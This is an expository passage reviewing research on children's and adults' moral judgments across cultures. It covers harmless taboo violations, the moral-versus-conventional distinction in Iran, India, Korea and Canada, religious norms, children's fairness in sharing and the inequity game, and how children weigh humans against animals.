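In 1993, Haidt, Koller and Dias published a study of what Haidt called harmless taboo violations. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place. In a third, a man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, and then cooks and eats it. After each story, the researchers asked whether anyone was hurt and, if so, who and how.

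They questioned people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre, which was fairly wealthy and westernized, and Recife, which was poorer and less westernized. People in Recife were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat the acts as moral transgressions, with Porto Alegre in between, as Shweder would have predicted. But in all three cities poorer people did so more than richer people, and this difference was much larger than the difference between cities. A comparison of countries can therefore mislead if researchers recruit richer people in one country than in another.

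Social domain theorists had a fair complaint about Haidt's questions. He counted an act as moral partly based on whether people wanted to stop or punish the person who did it, but people also punish breaches of convention. His other question tested whether a judgment applies elsewhere by describing one country where people often do the act and one where they never do, and asking whether both customs were all right. He didn't ask whether the act would still be wrong if somebody in charge allowed it, so he didn't test authority independence.

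The omission weakens Haidt's result but doesn't make it worthless. Someone who condemns a whole foreign country for its custom of eating dogs doesn't seem to regard that custom as something like a dress code. But much of his "moral" score might come from the punishment question, and only the full set of criterion judgments could show whether he treats eating dogs the way Turiel says people treat hitting.

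Another complaint is that people may not believe the acts are harmless. When Royzman and colleagues asked about the man who spits in his glass at dinner, most participants thought the other guests were worse off. An article in The Psychologist defends the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people understand every moral wrong through a template of harm. They notice harm in very different kinds of wrongdoing and infer it where there seems to be none. If that is true, participants may see a victim even in a story that was written without one.

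Filling in harm does little to support Turiel's account, however, because he holds that the child sees the harm and concludes that the act is wrong. If people first decide that an act is wrong and then find a victim for it, they are reasoning in the opposite direction.

In studies published in 2016 and 2020, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues corrected both faults. They used stories like Haidt's, about acts such as eating a pet dog that had been run over, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. They asked participants whether anyone was harmed, then asked questions close to Turiel's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts they had called harmless.

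This is the best evidence that harm isn't needed for the moral pattern, though the participants may understand "harmed" more narrowly than Turiel does. Someone who takes harm to mean injury could say that the mess in the temple harmed nobody and still think it wronged the worshippers. To rule this out, researchers would also have to ask whether the act was unfair or disrespectful to anyone, or violated anyone's rights.

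Turiel had found a similar case in America when he, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked high school and college students about incest as part of their study of abortion. A substantial number said that incest was wrong, and would be wrong in other countries too, regardless of law or common practice. Few of them mentioned harm, justice or rights. They typically said that incest was abnormal or went against the biological or religious order or custom. These were moral judgments by Turiel's own criteria, but he and his colleagues reserved the word "moral" for the simpler cases.

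If they define "moral" to cover only harm, unfairness and rights, then it is no discovery that people in every society treat only those things as moral. Turiel's interesting claim was that these are the only acts people condemn everywhere and regardless of what the authorities say. Given the students' views on incest and the answers Berniūnas collected, that claim is probably false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious and says that more studies with good methods are needed to decide.

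### One set of stories in four countries

Whether children outside the West distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention at all is a separate question from what people add to the moral domain. Psychologists have studied children in Nigeria, Zambia, Hong Kong and Korea with stories adapted to local life, but each study used different stories, so nobody could compare the countries directly. Using the same stories everywhere allows direct comparison, but the same act, such as putting on a bathing suit, may mean different things in Vancouver and Tehran.

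Yazdi's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning* (2022), describes a study designed to combine the benefits of both methods. Yazdi and her colleagues first gave the same stories to children in four countries, then wrote new stories for the country where the distinction looked weakest. They published a version of the study in *Developmental Science* in 2026.

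The first stage of the thesis included 268 children aged 5 to 10 (80 in Canada, 73 in India, 84 in Iran and 31 in Korea). In the moral stories, a child shoves another child, calls her a bad name or rips up her drawing. In the conventional stories, a child puts his shoes on the table at lunch, comes to school in a bathing suit, uses a teacher's first name or leaves toys on the floor. Children rated each act from 1 (very, very bad) to 6 (very, very good).

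Canadian children rated the conventional breaches about half a point more leniently than the moral ones. In Iran the gap was less than a tenth of a point and could easily have been chance. In India only the older children made the distinction. In Korea the gap was about a third of a point but unreliable, mainly because Korean children thought it was terrible to call a teacher by her first name. They gave this an average of 1.06, almost the worst possible score, and gave the other conventional breaches nearly 2. (The thesis's discussion says that Indian and Korean children rated moral breaches as worse, but its main statistical models don't bear this out for either group as a whole.)

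The researchers also asked whether each act would be okay in a faraway country, at a school with no rule against it, or if everyone else was doing it. The table shows how often children said yes.

| Country | Far away | No rule | Everyone does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Moral 10%, conventional 22% | Moral 34%, conventional 48% | Moral 10%, conventional 19% |
| India | Moral 9%, conventional 8% | Moral 22%, conventional 25% | Moral 25%, conventional 34% |
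| Korea | Moral 1%, conventional 3% | Moral 7%, conventional 15% | Moral 14%, conventional 33% |
| Iran | Moral 4%, conventional 9% | Moral 14%, conventional 15% | Moral 4%, conventional 6% |

The difference between moral and conventional breaches was reliable for all three questions only in Canada. In Korea it was reliable for the question about a breach everyone else was committing, in Iran it was borderline for two of the questions, and in India it was not reliable for any.

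Even the Canadian children made only a fairly modest distinction between moral and conventional breaches. Their answers were far from the textbook pattern, in which children accept wearing pajamas to school once no rule forbids it. About half of their answers condemned the conventional breaches at a school that had no rule against them, and more than three-quarters condemned them in a faraway country.

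The children in the other three countries took hurting people seriously and were, if anything, less willing than the Canadians to excuse shoving and name-calling when the rule was gone. The main difference was that they were also less willing to excuse shoes on the table. Shweder found a similar pattern in Bhubaneswar, where people treated most rules as moral and almost none as conventional.

Some of the differences between countries may come from the testing. Outside Canada, children gave the moral breaches an average of about 1.2 or 1.3 on a scale that starts at 1, "very, very bad". A child who gives a shove that rating and thinks shoes on the table are bad too has little room to show which is worse. In India and Korea, teachers were in the classroom during the test, which may have discouraged children from saying that it's fine to be rude to a teacher. The Indian children also heard the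 stories in English, with a translator present.

The comparison also has a statistical weakness. Finding a clear gap between moral and conventional ratings in Canada and an unclear one in Korea doesn't show that the two countries differ. When Yazdi put all four countries into one model, only Iran's gap was reliably smaller than Canada's for children of average age. With 31 Korean children, the study could easily have missed a real distinction.

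### Stories written for Iran

Yazdi suspected that the Iranian result came more from the stories than from the children. Iranian schools teach Islamic rules, and the state enforces some of them, including rules about dress. A boy who wears a bathing suit to school in Tehran may be breaking a religious or state rule as well as a school rule. Calling a teacher by her first name can also seem like an insult to an older person, which gives her a reason to be hurt.

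The researchers therefore asked Iranian adults of varied education and income about local customs, and wrote eight new stories. Four were about customs with no religious or legal weight. In these, a child turns their back on their grandmother, wears house slippers to a birthday party, keeps their shoes on in a friend's living room, or drinks water in front of guests without offering them any. The other four were about religious rules that people can break without legal punishment. In one, a girl who isn't fasting eats ice cream in front of people who are, and in another, a boy tells a joke in the middle of prayer. The last two were about praying without washing first and wearing bright red during Muharram, a month of mourning.

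In the thesis, 63 Iranian children aged 5 to 14 judged these stories and the seven old ones. They again rated the old conventional breaches as bad as the moral ones. But they rated breaches of Iranian custom almost half a point more leniently, about the same gap as in Canada. They rated the religious breaches as bad as the moral ones.

The researchers then asked when each act would be okay, and added questions about foreigners and non-Muslims. The figures in the table are calculated from the thesis's statistical models. A figure of 2 means the odds of a child allowing the act were twice the odds of allowing a moral breach.

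| Would it be okay... | Old conventional stories | Iranian customs | Religious rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| in a faraway country? | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| with no rule at school? | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| if everyone else did it? | 3.5 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| for a foreigner? | 1.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| for a non-Muslim? | 1.5 | 5.9 | 10.8 |

All of these differences are reliable except the 1.1, the 1.7 and the 1.5.

Children thought joking during prayer was as bad as ripping up a drawing, yet they were much more willing to allow it in other countries. These judgments are consistent because how bad a breach is and how widely the rule applies are different questions. Driving on the right, for example, is a very serious matter in Britain but proper in France. An Iranian child can think that a Muslim who jokes during prayer has gravely offended God, and also that the duty depends on who and where someone is. Ripping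 up a girl's drawing is different because it upsets her in any country.

The children's reasons fit this explanation. Apart from complaints about disrespect, which were common for every kind of story, they most often explained the religious breaches by religion, the moral ones by injury and the conventional ones by social order. They were also far more likely to call the religious breaches sins. Whether everyone else was joking during prayer made little difference to them, presumably because they believed God's view didn't depend on what a boy's classmates did.

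It's harder to explain why children found a religious breach more acceptable at a school with no rule against it, since a school can't release anyone from a duty to God. Perhaps some children took the question to mean that nobody there expected the duty to be kept. The ice cream story also includes an ordinary social reason not to eat, since eating in front of hungry people is unkind. In a faraway country, the people nearby might not be hungry.

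The thesis offers some support for the suspicion about the old stories. Children were as likely to say that the conventional breaches in the old stories should be illegal as they were to say this about the moral breaches. They were much less likely to say it about breaches of Iranian custom. They were most likely to say it about religious breaches, although the researchers had picked ones that Iranian law doesn't punish.

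### Whom a religious rule binds

Religious rules matter for this debate because they don't fit neatly into either of Turiel's categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1993 study by Nucci and Turiel in which orthodox Jewish children thought that breaking various religious rules would be wrong whatever the authorities said, but not wrong for everybody. Their judgments met only one of the two criteria that are supposed to identify a moral judgment.

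In *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018) asked 100 Hindu and Muslim children aged 9 to 15 who has to follow religious rules. The children lived in Gujarat, an Indian state with a history of violence between the two groups. In one story, described in Quartz's *Kids in India might be the future of religious tolerance*, a Muslim called Masood eats beef, which Hindu rules forbid. The researchers asked the children whether this was okay, why, how serious it was and what other Muslims would think.

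UC Santa Cruz's *Children in India exhibit religious tolerance, study finds* (2018) reports that almost none of the participants thought Muslim children should follow Hindu rules. Most said it was okay for Masood, a Muslim child, to break a Hindu rule because he wasn't Hindu. At least half thought Muslim children should follow Muslim rules, such as the one against worshipping idols. Muslim children were stricter than Hindu children about members of their own group breaking its rules.

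By contrast, 95% of the children said that it was not okay to hit people, and most said that hitting would be wrong even if religious authorities or a god permitted it. A child who thinks "wrong" means "forbidden by whoever is in charge" could hardly give that answer, since a god would be the highest authority.

The beef story also bears on the dispute about the chicken dinner. A Hindu child who objects to beef because killing a holy animal does a terrible wrong to the cow should object to Masood's meal too, since the cow is no better off if a Muslim eats it. Most Hindu children didn't object. They seem to believe that Hindus must not eat beef, rather than that nobody may harm a holy animal. If Turiel's reply to Shweder is right about Bhubaneswar, people there should think that a Christian son who eats chicken after his father's death also harms his father, unless they believe that Christian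 souls work differently. Asking them about a Christian son would be a simple way to test how much their objection depends on harm.

Children in Gujarat may have been more tolerant with an interviewer than they are with their neighbours. They also live among people who follow other rules, while children in a temple community may not. Levine, Rottman and their colleagues (2019) found that Mormon and Muslim participants treated their own religious norms as moral matters, but Jewish participants did not. The research protocol *The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior* describes a larger planned comparison across cultures, in which children will judge religious norms, norms against harming people and norms about dress.

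### Whether changing the stories is a fair test

A sceptic could say that Yazdi and her colleagues got the answer they wanted by changing the test. They rewrote stories only for the group with the weakest result, and they replaced only the conventional ones, choosing customs with no legal or religious weight. It is unsurprising that children think shoving someone is worse than wearing slippers to a party. If researchers can keep replacing stories until children judge the two kinds of violation differently, the test could never show that a society lacks the distinction.

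How damaging this is depends on what is supposed to be universal. The old stories fairly test the claim that children everywhere put the same acts in the same categories, and Korean children's horror at using a teacher's first name shows that it is false. A weaker claim is that children everywhere have both categories but put different acts in them. To test that, researchers have to start with something that local people regard as a mere custom, just as they would have to test speakers in their own languages to find out whether they all distinguish questions from statements.

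Tailoring the stories is fair if researchers choose them without knowing how children will answer, and then test new children. Yazdi's team chose theirs by asking local adults. They also measured more than how bad the acts were, which helps address Fitton and Dowker's worry that the task only separates serious offences from trivial ones. The religious breaches are especially useful for this, because children thought them as bad as the moral breaches but answered differently about the two when asked about faraway countries. The researchers expected Iranian children to find the breaches of custom especially rude, but the children thought them less rude than the moral breaches.

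The tailoring may not explain the whole change. When the researchers changed the place, the rule or what everyone else was doing, children in the second stage were readier to excuse even the old conventional breaches, which nobody had rewritten, than the moral ones. The second group was also about two and a half years older on average than the first Iranian group and had a wider range of acts to compare. Age or practice could have produced part of the distinction that seemed to come from the new stories.

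A more convincing version would tailor the stories in every country, using some that might weaken the distinction and others that might strengthen it. Canada also has customs with legal weight. If Canadian children heard about a boy who comes to school naked instead of in a bathing suit, their distinction might shrink too, and Canada's clear result would then depend on a lucky choice of stories. According to Yazdi's abstract, the two-stage method captured the distinction in all four countries, but the second stage took place only in Iran. The evidence remains thin for Korea and mixed for India, although the children in Gujarat who said Masood could eat his beef understood that some rules bind only some people.

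The evidence best supports a modest universality. Children in all four countries condemned shoving, insults and destroying someone's drawing, and seldom changed their minds when the setting was different. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the 2026 version of Yazdi's study for the claim that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. Societies vary much more in how many other acts they treat as seriously, and in who must follow the rules against those acts.

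That claim is limited to unprovoked harm. According to the same entry, cultures disagree about whether people may use force to defend their honour or because an authority orders it. In 2015 the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and colleagues asked about the kind of adult harms that Kelly and colleagues had used, and the answers again differed sharply from Turiel's pattern. Children may learn very early that it is wrong to hurt people without a reason, and then spend years learning which reasons their society accepts.

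## Fairness from equal shares to merit, need and local norms

A child who is sure that unfairness is wrong still has to decide what a fair share is. Piaget thought that children work this out by bargaining with each other. Later psychologists, including William Damon in *The Social World of the Child* (1977), asked children how to divide rewards between characters in stories. In this early work, as summarized in *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013), children first based their reasoning on what they or the main character wanted, then insisted that everybody get the same, and later took into account who had worked hardest and who needed most.

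It is less clear whether a child who stops insisting on equal shares has changed her values, because she may have noticed facts she used to overlook.

### Six sweets

Suppose Maya and Ben pick up litter for a neighbour, who gives them six sweets to share as a reward. Maya fills five bags and Ben fills one. Maya also has four sweets at home, and Ben has none.

| Principle | Rule | Maya gets | Ben gets |
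|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | The same for each child | 3 | 3 |
| Merit | One sweet for each bag filled | 5 | 1 |
| Need | Both end up with the same total | 1 | 5 |

Psychologists call the first division equal and the other two equitable. A child can also mix merit and need. If she gives merit a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and need a weight of 1 − *w*, Maya gets 5*w* + 1(1 − *w*), or 1 + 4*w* sweets. Maya gets four sweets if *w* is three-quarters and three if it is one half, so a child who weighs merit and need equally hands out the same shares as a child who considers neither. Researchers therefore learn little from a single equal division, and usually vary one consideration at a time.

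### When work and need begin to count

Toddlers of 15 to 21 months already expect people to divide things equally, according to *Perspective taking as a mechanism for children's developing preferences for equitable distributions*. In three studies cited in *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect* (Engelmann and Tomasello, 2019), three-year-olds gave more to whoever had contributed more to a joint task. In other studies, children gave nothing to a partner who had done nothing.

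In a University of Chicago doctoral thesis, Huppert cites one of the same three studies as evidence that young children prefer equality even when one partner has worked harder. Both descriptions could be right if three-year-olds notice who did the work but usually still favor equal shares.

Children seem to take longer to consider need. Huppert describes a 2016 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues in which three-year-olds preferred equal shares, while five-year-olds favoured a needy puppet and a hard-working puppet over a neutral one, and eight-year-olds did so more strongly. In another 2016 study, Rizzo and Killen found that seven- and eight-year-olds judged an equitable division better than an equal one when the recipients started out unequal.

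The sequence has exceptions. Preschoolers sometimes give more to a child who is already rich, and *Why do preschoolers perpetuate inequalities?* reports that they do this both when sharing their own things and when dividing things between others. They may like the rich child better. *Preschoolers' Understanding of Merit in Two Asian Societies* found that Chinese and Japanese five-year-olds use merit much as Western children do. But *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited* reports a difference between countries in how children respond to need. Chinese children aged four to six preferred equal shares to shares based on need, while American children of five and six gave more to the poor.

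Huppert and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 2,163 children aged 4 to 11 in cities in 13 countries. In three rounds, each child divided four candies between two imaginary children. In one round, one recipient had lots of candies and the other had hardly any. In another, one had done all their work and the other had played all day. In the last, one had a leg in a cast. The participants couldn't keep any candy, so greed didn't affect how they divided it.

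The 2019 version of *The development of children's preferences for equality and equity* reports that children in all 13 countries moved away from equal division as they got older, and did so earlier in more individualistic countries. According to *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children's Cognition?*, children in the more individualistic countries were also more willing to give extra to the poor and the hard-working, while children in more collectivist countries gave more to the injured.

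Giving the injured child extra candy may be kindness rather than fairness, since candy can make up for having less candy but can't heal a leg. The cultural explanation is also rough, because the researchers gave each country a single score for individualism, from 12 for Cuba to 91 for the United States, and countries that far apart differ in many other ways.

### Knowing the fair share and giving it

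Children are much less fair when they are sharing something of their own. Smith, Blake and Harris tested 102 children aged 3 to 8 at a museum in Boston. Each child received four scented stickers. Some could give any number of them to another child who would visit later, while others only said how many they should give. Another 59 children predicted how many they would give. The table shows the averages.

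| Age | Should give | Predicted giving | Actually gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

The youngest children knew the rule and thought it applied to them, but they broke it. They didn't expect other children to be selfish. They guessed that a previous visitor had left them nearly three of the four stickers, though this may have been wishful thinking.

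The evidence is against weak self-control as the explanation. Children who lacked self-control would have meant to share and then given in to temptation, but the younger ones predicted that they would keep most of the stickers. Children also took a test of self-control in which they had to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun and "day" when they saw the moon. Those who did better on the test shared more, but only because they were older.

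Smith and colleagues conclude that children give the norm more weight as they grow up. The children's reasons fit this conclusion. Among those whose reasons the researchers could classify, 20% of the youngest cited fairness or kindness to explain what they had actually given, compared with 81% of the oldest. But children may choose a reason to suit what they have just done, and only 11 of the three- and four-year-olds had real stickers to share.

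How much children share depends on what they have to give up as well as on the norm. In another of Huppert's studies, children aged 4 to 9 could share ten snacks. Hungrier children gave away fewer, although a first wave of testing found no clear effect of hunger on how many stickers children shared. Hunger presumably makes a snack harder to give up without changing a child's idea of fairness.

### The inequity game

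How a child divides stickers might reflect selfishness or generosity rather than a sense of fairness. The inequity game separates fairness from generosity by letting a child refuse a division, which leaves everyone with nothing.

Two children sit facing each other, and an experimenter puts treats on a tray for each of them. One child, the actor, decides whether to accept or reject the offer. Pulling a green handle accepts it, tipping the trays outwards so that both children get their treats. Pulling a red handle rejects it, tipping the trays inwards so that all the treats fall into a bowl that neither child can have. Both a greedy actor and a generous one should therefore accept every offer.

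In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) had 866 pairs of children play this game. The actors were 4 to 15 years old and lived in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Each actor received 16 offers. Eight were equal, with one treat for each child. In the other eight, some actors were offered one treat and their partners four, while the rest were offered four and their partners one. The researchers compared how often children refused unequal and equal offers, so that a child who simply liked pulling the red handle wouldn't count as fair.

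In all seven societies, children came to reject splits that gave them less than their partner. American and Canadian children did so by the age of four to six, but Mexican children only by about ten. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject splits that gave them more, and they did so several years later.

Refusing a smaller share may have little to do with fairness. A child who gives up one treat so that her partner loses four may just not want to fall behind a rival. Blake and colleagues point out that many of the Mexican pairs, from a Maya village of about 500 people, already knew each other, so they may have felt less rivalry. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* found that children refused the smaller share more often when a partner was there, but sometimes refused it even without one, so some refusals seem to come from disappointment alone.

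Refusing to get more is better evidence of fairness, because the child gives up four treats to stop her partner from getting only one. In the same experiments, eight- and nine-year-olds did this only when a partner was present. Blake and colleagues allow that these children may have wanted to be fair or just to look fair. They also suggest that the Ugandan children may have picked up Western norms from the teachers and researchers who often visited their schools. Finding out would require testing children in other Ugandan communities.

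The differences between societies could also come from how children play the game, such as a habit of accepting whatever an adult offers or answering before thinking it over. Amir, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Signatures of Inequity Aversion in Children Across Seven Societies*, reanalysed data from 807 of the children using a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a build-up of evidence until the child has enough to accept or refuse. The speed and direction of the build-up, called the drift rate, reflect how much the child likes or dislikes the offer. Habits, caution and slow movements affect choices and reaction times in other ways. The drift rate best explained the differences between societies, so the children did seem to differ in how much they disliked unequal offers, though the model doesn't explain why.

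Both versions of the game also use treats that nobody has earned. Engelmann and Tomasello describe experiments in which two children had to pull together to get the rewards. Even three-year-olds objected to getting either less or more than their partner, and they often evened out the shares themselves. They didn't do this when they walked into a room and found the same unequal rewards, or when each child had worked alone. The inequity game therefore doesn't show that American children have no objection to getting more until they are eight. But most of the evidence on working together comes from Western children, so we don't know whether it would lead children everywhere to object to getting more.

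### What each community thinks is right

Refusing a four-to-one split means throwing away all five treats. A child who accepts it may not care about fairness, or may think that wasting food is worse. The seven-society study couldn't distinguish between these reasons because it didn't measure what people in each society thought the child should do.

Dorsa Amir, Katherine McAuliffe and their colleagues asked this in a 2026 study in *Science Advances*. They tested more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and Shuar communities in the Ecuadorian Amazon, who live by hunting and small-scale farming. The children played four games about sharing sweets, returning favours, forgiving mistakes and telling the truth, according to Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development*. Doing the right thing in these games often meant giving something up.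 The fairness game again let children accept or refuse uneven divisions. The researchers also asked more than 160 other children and nearly 90 adults what people ought to do, according to Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation*.

Young children in all five societies mostly acted in their own interest. From about the age of eight, they behaved more in line with what adults in their community thought was right, especially in the games about fairness and trust. In some places, this meant refusing an unfair advantage. Shuar children instead tried to avoid waste and get the most out of the sweets available. Amir says this is the Shuar norm. Where food is sometimes scarce, avoiding waste may matter more than making shares equal.

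Other studies show the same disagreement about waste. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) found that Finnish children from the age of five would rather throw an extra item away than keep it and have more than someone else. Ugandan children in an earlier study preferred to hand out an extra item, even though one recipient then got more. Children who hand the item out may value fairness as much as those who throw it away, but object more strongly to waste.

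The 2026 study is better evidence that children's behavior comes to match local norms than that the norms cause the change. Shuar children and adults have both experienced food shortages, so each group could have concluded independently that waste is bad. McAuliffe's team is now comparing how much children copy adults with how much they copy other children, which should help show whether norms cause the change.

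With honesty too, children often knew they should tell the truth before they did so consistently. People agreed much more about forgiveness. Children and adults in all five societies thought that people should forgive accidents, which supports the earlier evidence that concern with intentions is widespread. This support for forgiveness surprised McAuliffe, whose laboratory had often found that people want to punish. She suspects that earlier experiments made people look more punitive than they are because they didn't offer forgiveness as an option.

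Children punish unfairness when given the option. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. The children could make a personal sacrifice to stop one absent child from sharing selfishly with another. The researchers' summary, *Children across societies punish unfairness*, reports that children in these countries responded similarly and were willing to make that sacrifice. Children may therefore agree that selfish sharing is wrong well before they agree on how far to go to avoid it.

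### Why one group has less

In the cases so far, one child has had more than another either for no reason or because of work. Outside experiments, whole groups have less than others, and a child's view of this may depend on what she thinks caused it. Suppose the neighbour gave girls five bags each and boys only one. Ben's single bag would not show how hard he was willing to work, so a child who believes in merit would have no reason to give Maya five sweets.

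Children seem to consider what caused an inequality. *The Origins of Intergroup Resource Inequality Influence Children's Decision* reviews research in which children accepted inequalities between individuals that came from effort or performance, but tried to correct those based on gender or race.

In 2016, Laura Elenbaas and Melanie Killen told Black and white American children about hospitals that had fewer medical supplies than others. These hospitals served Black children in one version and white children in the other. Forbes and colleagues report that 10- and 11-year-olds condemned the shortage more than 5- and 6-year-olds did, whichever group it affected. But when the children handed out new supplies themselves, the older ones did more than the younger ones to correct the shortage only if it affected the hospitals for Black children. Unlike the younger children, they also knew that white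 Americans tend to be richer. They may have seen the shortage at hospitals for Black children as part of a pattern and the shortage at hospitals for white children as bad luck. The study can't establish this, because the two age groups differed in many ways besides their knowledge of wealth.

Children find it harder to correct an inequality that benefits them. Michael Rizzo and Killen (2020) put children aged 3 to 8 into groups that had either more or less than another group, because of either merit or gender. Children with less judged the inequality more harshly than children with more. Older children in the advantaged groups were less likely to make the inequality worse, but they mostly divided new resources equally and seldom gave extra to the group that had less. If one group has four sweets and the other has none, giving each group three more leaves the gap at four.

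McGuire and colleagues (2019) asked British pupils to divide resources between rival schools. Children aged 7 to 11 divided them equally whatever their group favoured. Teenagers paid more attention to a group norm of helping whoever had less, but those who followed it were mainly the ones at a disadvantage.

The most direct test of whether the cause of an inequality matters to children is *Structural explanations for inequality reduce children's biases and promote rectification* (Leshin and Rhodes, 2023), which varied only the explanation given to 206 children aged 5 to 10. Some heard that the high-status group had created the unequal rules, some that a neutral third party had, and others a comparison explanation. Children who heard that the high-status group was responsible thought the inequality was less fair and gave resources to the low-status group more often than children in either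 of the other groups.

New information about causes can therefore change how children divide things, but the result fits poorly with the view that they care mainly about disadvantage. Hearing that a third party had made the rules did not have the same effect, even though the low-status group was no more to blame in that case. The children may have been objecting to a group rigging the rules for its own benefit, rather than to others having less.

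### One commitment or several

Engelmann and Tomasello think most of these judgments come from a single desire for people to treat each other as equals. In their view, children care about shares mainly because a division shows how the divider regards the recipients. By default, equal treatment means giving everyone the same amount, but if one child has worked harder or has less, it means giving equal amounts for equal work or equal need. An older child who gives Maya more would then hold the same value as a younger child who insists on three sweets each, but would take into account facts the younger child ignores.

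Killen and Dahl (2021), in *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change*, give an example of how facts can change a person's judgment about fair pay without changing the principle of merit behind it. Someone says that Mary should earn more than Martin because she worked harder, then learns that they worked equally hard and says they should earn the same.

The best evidence for equal respect comes from children who accept unequal shares. From about the age of five, children accept getting less if a fair spinning wheel decides it, but not if the wheel is biased. Some choose the wheel over an equal division that would mean throwing something away. In another experiment, two puppets outvoted a child and gave her a smaller share, and children minded this less if they had had a say in the decision. Engelmann and Tomasello argue that a dislike of favouritism explains how children react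 to the wheel but not to the vote, whereas equal respect explains both reactions.

In another experiment, children and their partners each ended up with five items. In one version the partner gave the child five from a pile of ten, and in the other the partner took five from the child's ten. Three- and five-year-olds were later more generous to the partner who gave. This is limited evidence that the children who lost items felt disrespected, because the first group gained five items and the second lost five. Children could prefer a partner who gave them items over one who took them without feeling any disrespect.

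The other reading is that equality, merit and need are separate principles, and that children learn how much weight to give each. Killen and Dahl describe even young children as balancing the three, an example of the coordination of concerns that Dahl and Srinivasan list among the sources of moral change. This reading makes differences between societies easier to explain. When Engelmann and colleagues studied seven-year-olds in Kenya, China and Germany, children in all three countries favoured friends, but the Chinese and German children paid more attention to who had done more work than the Kenyan children did. Huppert cites a similar difference between adults. People in Hong Kong thought unequal shares were fairer when based on merit than when based on need, while people in Indonesia thought the opposite. Neither group seems to have been missing a fact about the recipients that would explain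 the disagreement.

Equal respect alone can't settle how to divide six sweets. Dividing them by bags of litter collected respects Maya and Ben as workers, while evening out their totals, including the sweets they have at home, respects them as people who both like sweets. Two children could know all these facts, want to treat Maya and Ben as equals, and still disagree about the division. Equal respect explains well why children demand a reason before they depart from equal shares, but explaining how far they depart also requires knowing how much weight they give to work and to what each child already has.

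Both readings also fail to explain why a four-year-old who says she should give away two stickers keeps nearly all of them. She already accepts the principle and knows the facts. Between four and eight, she mainly comes to give fairness more weight against her own wish for stickers. This is a different change from learning to weigh Maya's work against Ben's need.

Engelmann and Tomasello argue that children object to unequal shares because they feel disrespected. They predict that a child will hardly mind getting one sweet to another child's four if nobody else knows about it, including the person who handed them out. If she objects just as strongly, she must want something besides respect, possibly just more sweets.

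## How children's moral concern for animals changes

As children grow up, their values about animals seem to change, not just their knowledge. If a girl objects to hurting others and then learns that people kill pigs to make bacon, she should turn against bacon if her values stay the same. Some children do, but most keep eating it and become adults who know much more about farming than they did at five but rank animals much further below people.

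A rule against hurting others also leaves open which beings have moral standing, meaning that they can be wronged. Most people think that a dog has moral standing and a rock doesn't. Standing is different from priority, since someone can believe that a pig can be wronged and still think that one person matters more than a thousand pigs. As children grow up, they could stop believing that animals have standing, or just give them lower priority.

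### Two sinking boats

For *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues recruited 622 people for two studies and analysed the answers of 554. The first study compared 207 children aged 5 to 9 with 222 adults. Participants imagined two sinking boats whose passengers couldn't swim, and they could save only one boat. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred. Participants could also say that they couldn't decide, and the table below excludes those who did.

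| On the boats | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person and one dog | 35% saved the person, 28% the dog | 85% saved the person, 8% the dog |
| One person and one pig | 57% saved the person, 18% the pig | 93% saved the person, 3% the pig |

Choosing between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the person. Most children also saved ten pigs rather than one person. The choices between one person and one animal are better evidence of how children value each animal, because someone who thinks a person is worth fifty dogs would still save 100 dogs.

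The researchers combined each participant's choices into a score from about −15 (always save the animals) to 15 (always save the people). Adults averaged 9.9 when the animals were dogs and 12.3 when they were pigs. Children averaged 4.6 with pigs and 0.2 with dogs, so they showed no reliable preference between people and dogs.

Young children may like big numbers, so the researchers also asked whether to save one person or ten plates. The pattern held when they left out the children who chose the plates. Children may also have been saying which passengers they liked best, so in the second study the researchers asked 61 children aged 7 to 9 and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. This time the children put people slightly ahead of dogs, with a score of 1.7, but adults scored 10.7. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) replicated the difference between children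 and adults in Poland.

Wilks and colleagues had expected children to favour people more as they got older, but nine-year-olds answered much as five-year-olds did. Either children start to favour people more in adolescence, or today's children differ from today's adults for some other reason. Older adults favoured people over dogs more strongly than younger adults did, which could mean that attitudes to animals are changing from one generation to the next. If so, some of these children may never favour people as strongly as the adults in the study did.

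Contact with dogs also mattered in the first study. Children who regularly spent time with a dog tended to favour dogs over people, while other children favoured people. The second, smaller study found no reliable difference between these groups. A child who has a dog at home might find it hard to let one drown, and this needn't reflect any general view about animals.

### Pets and farm animals

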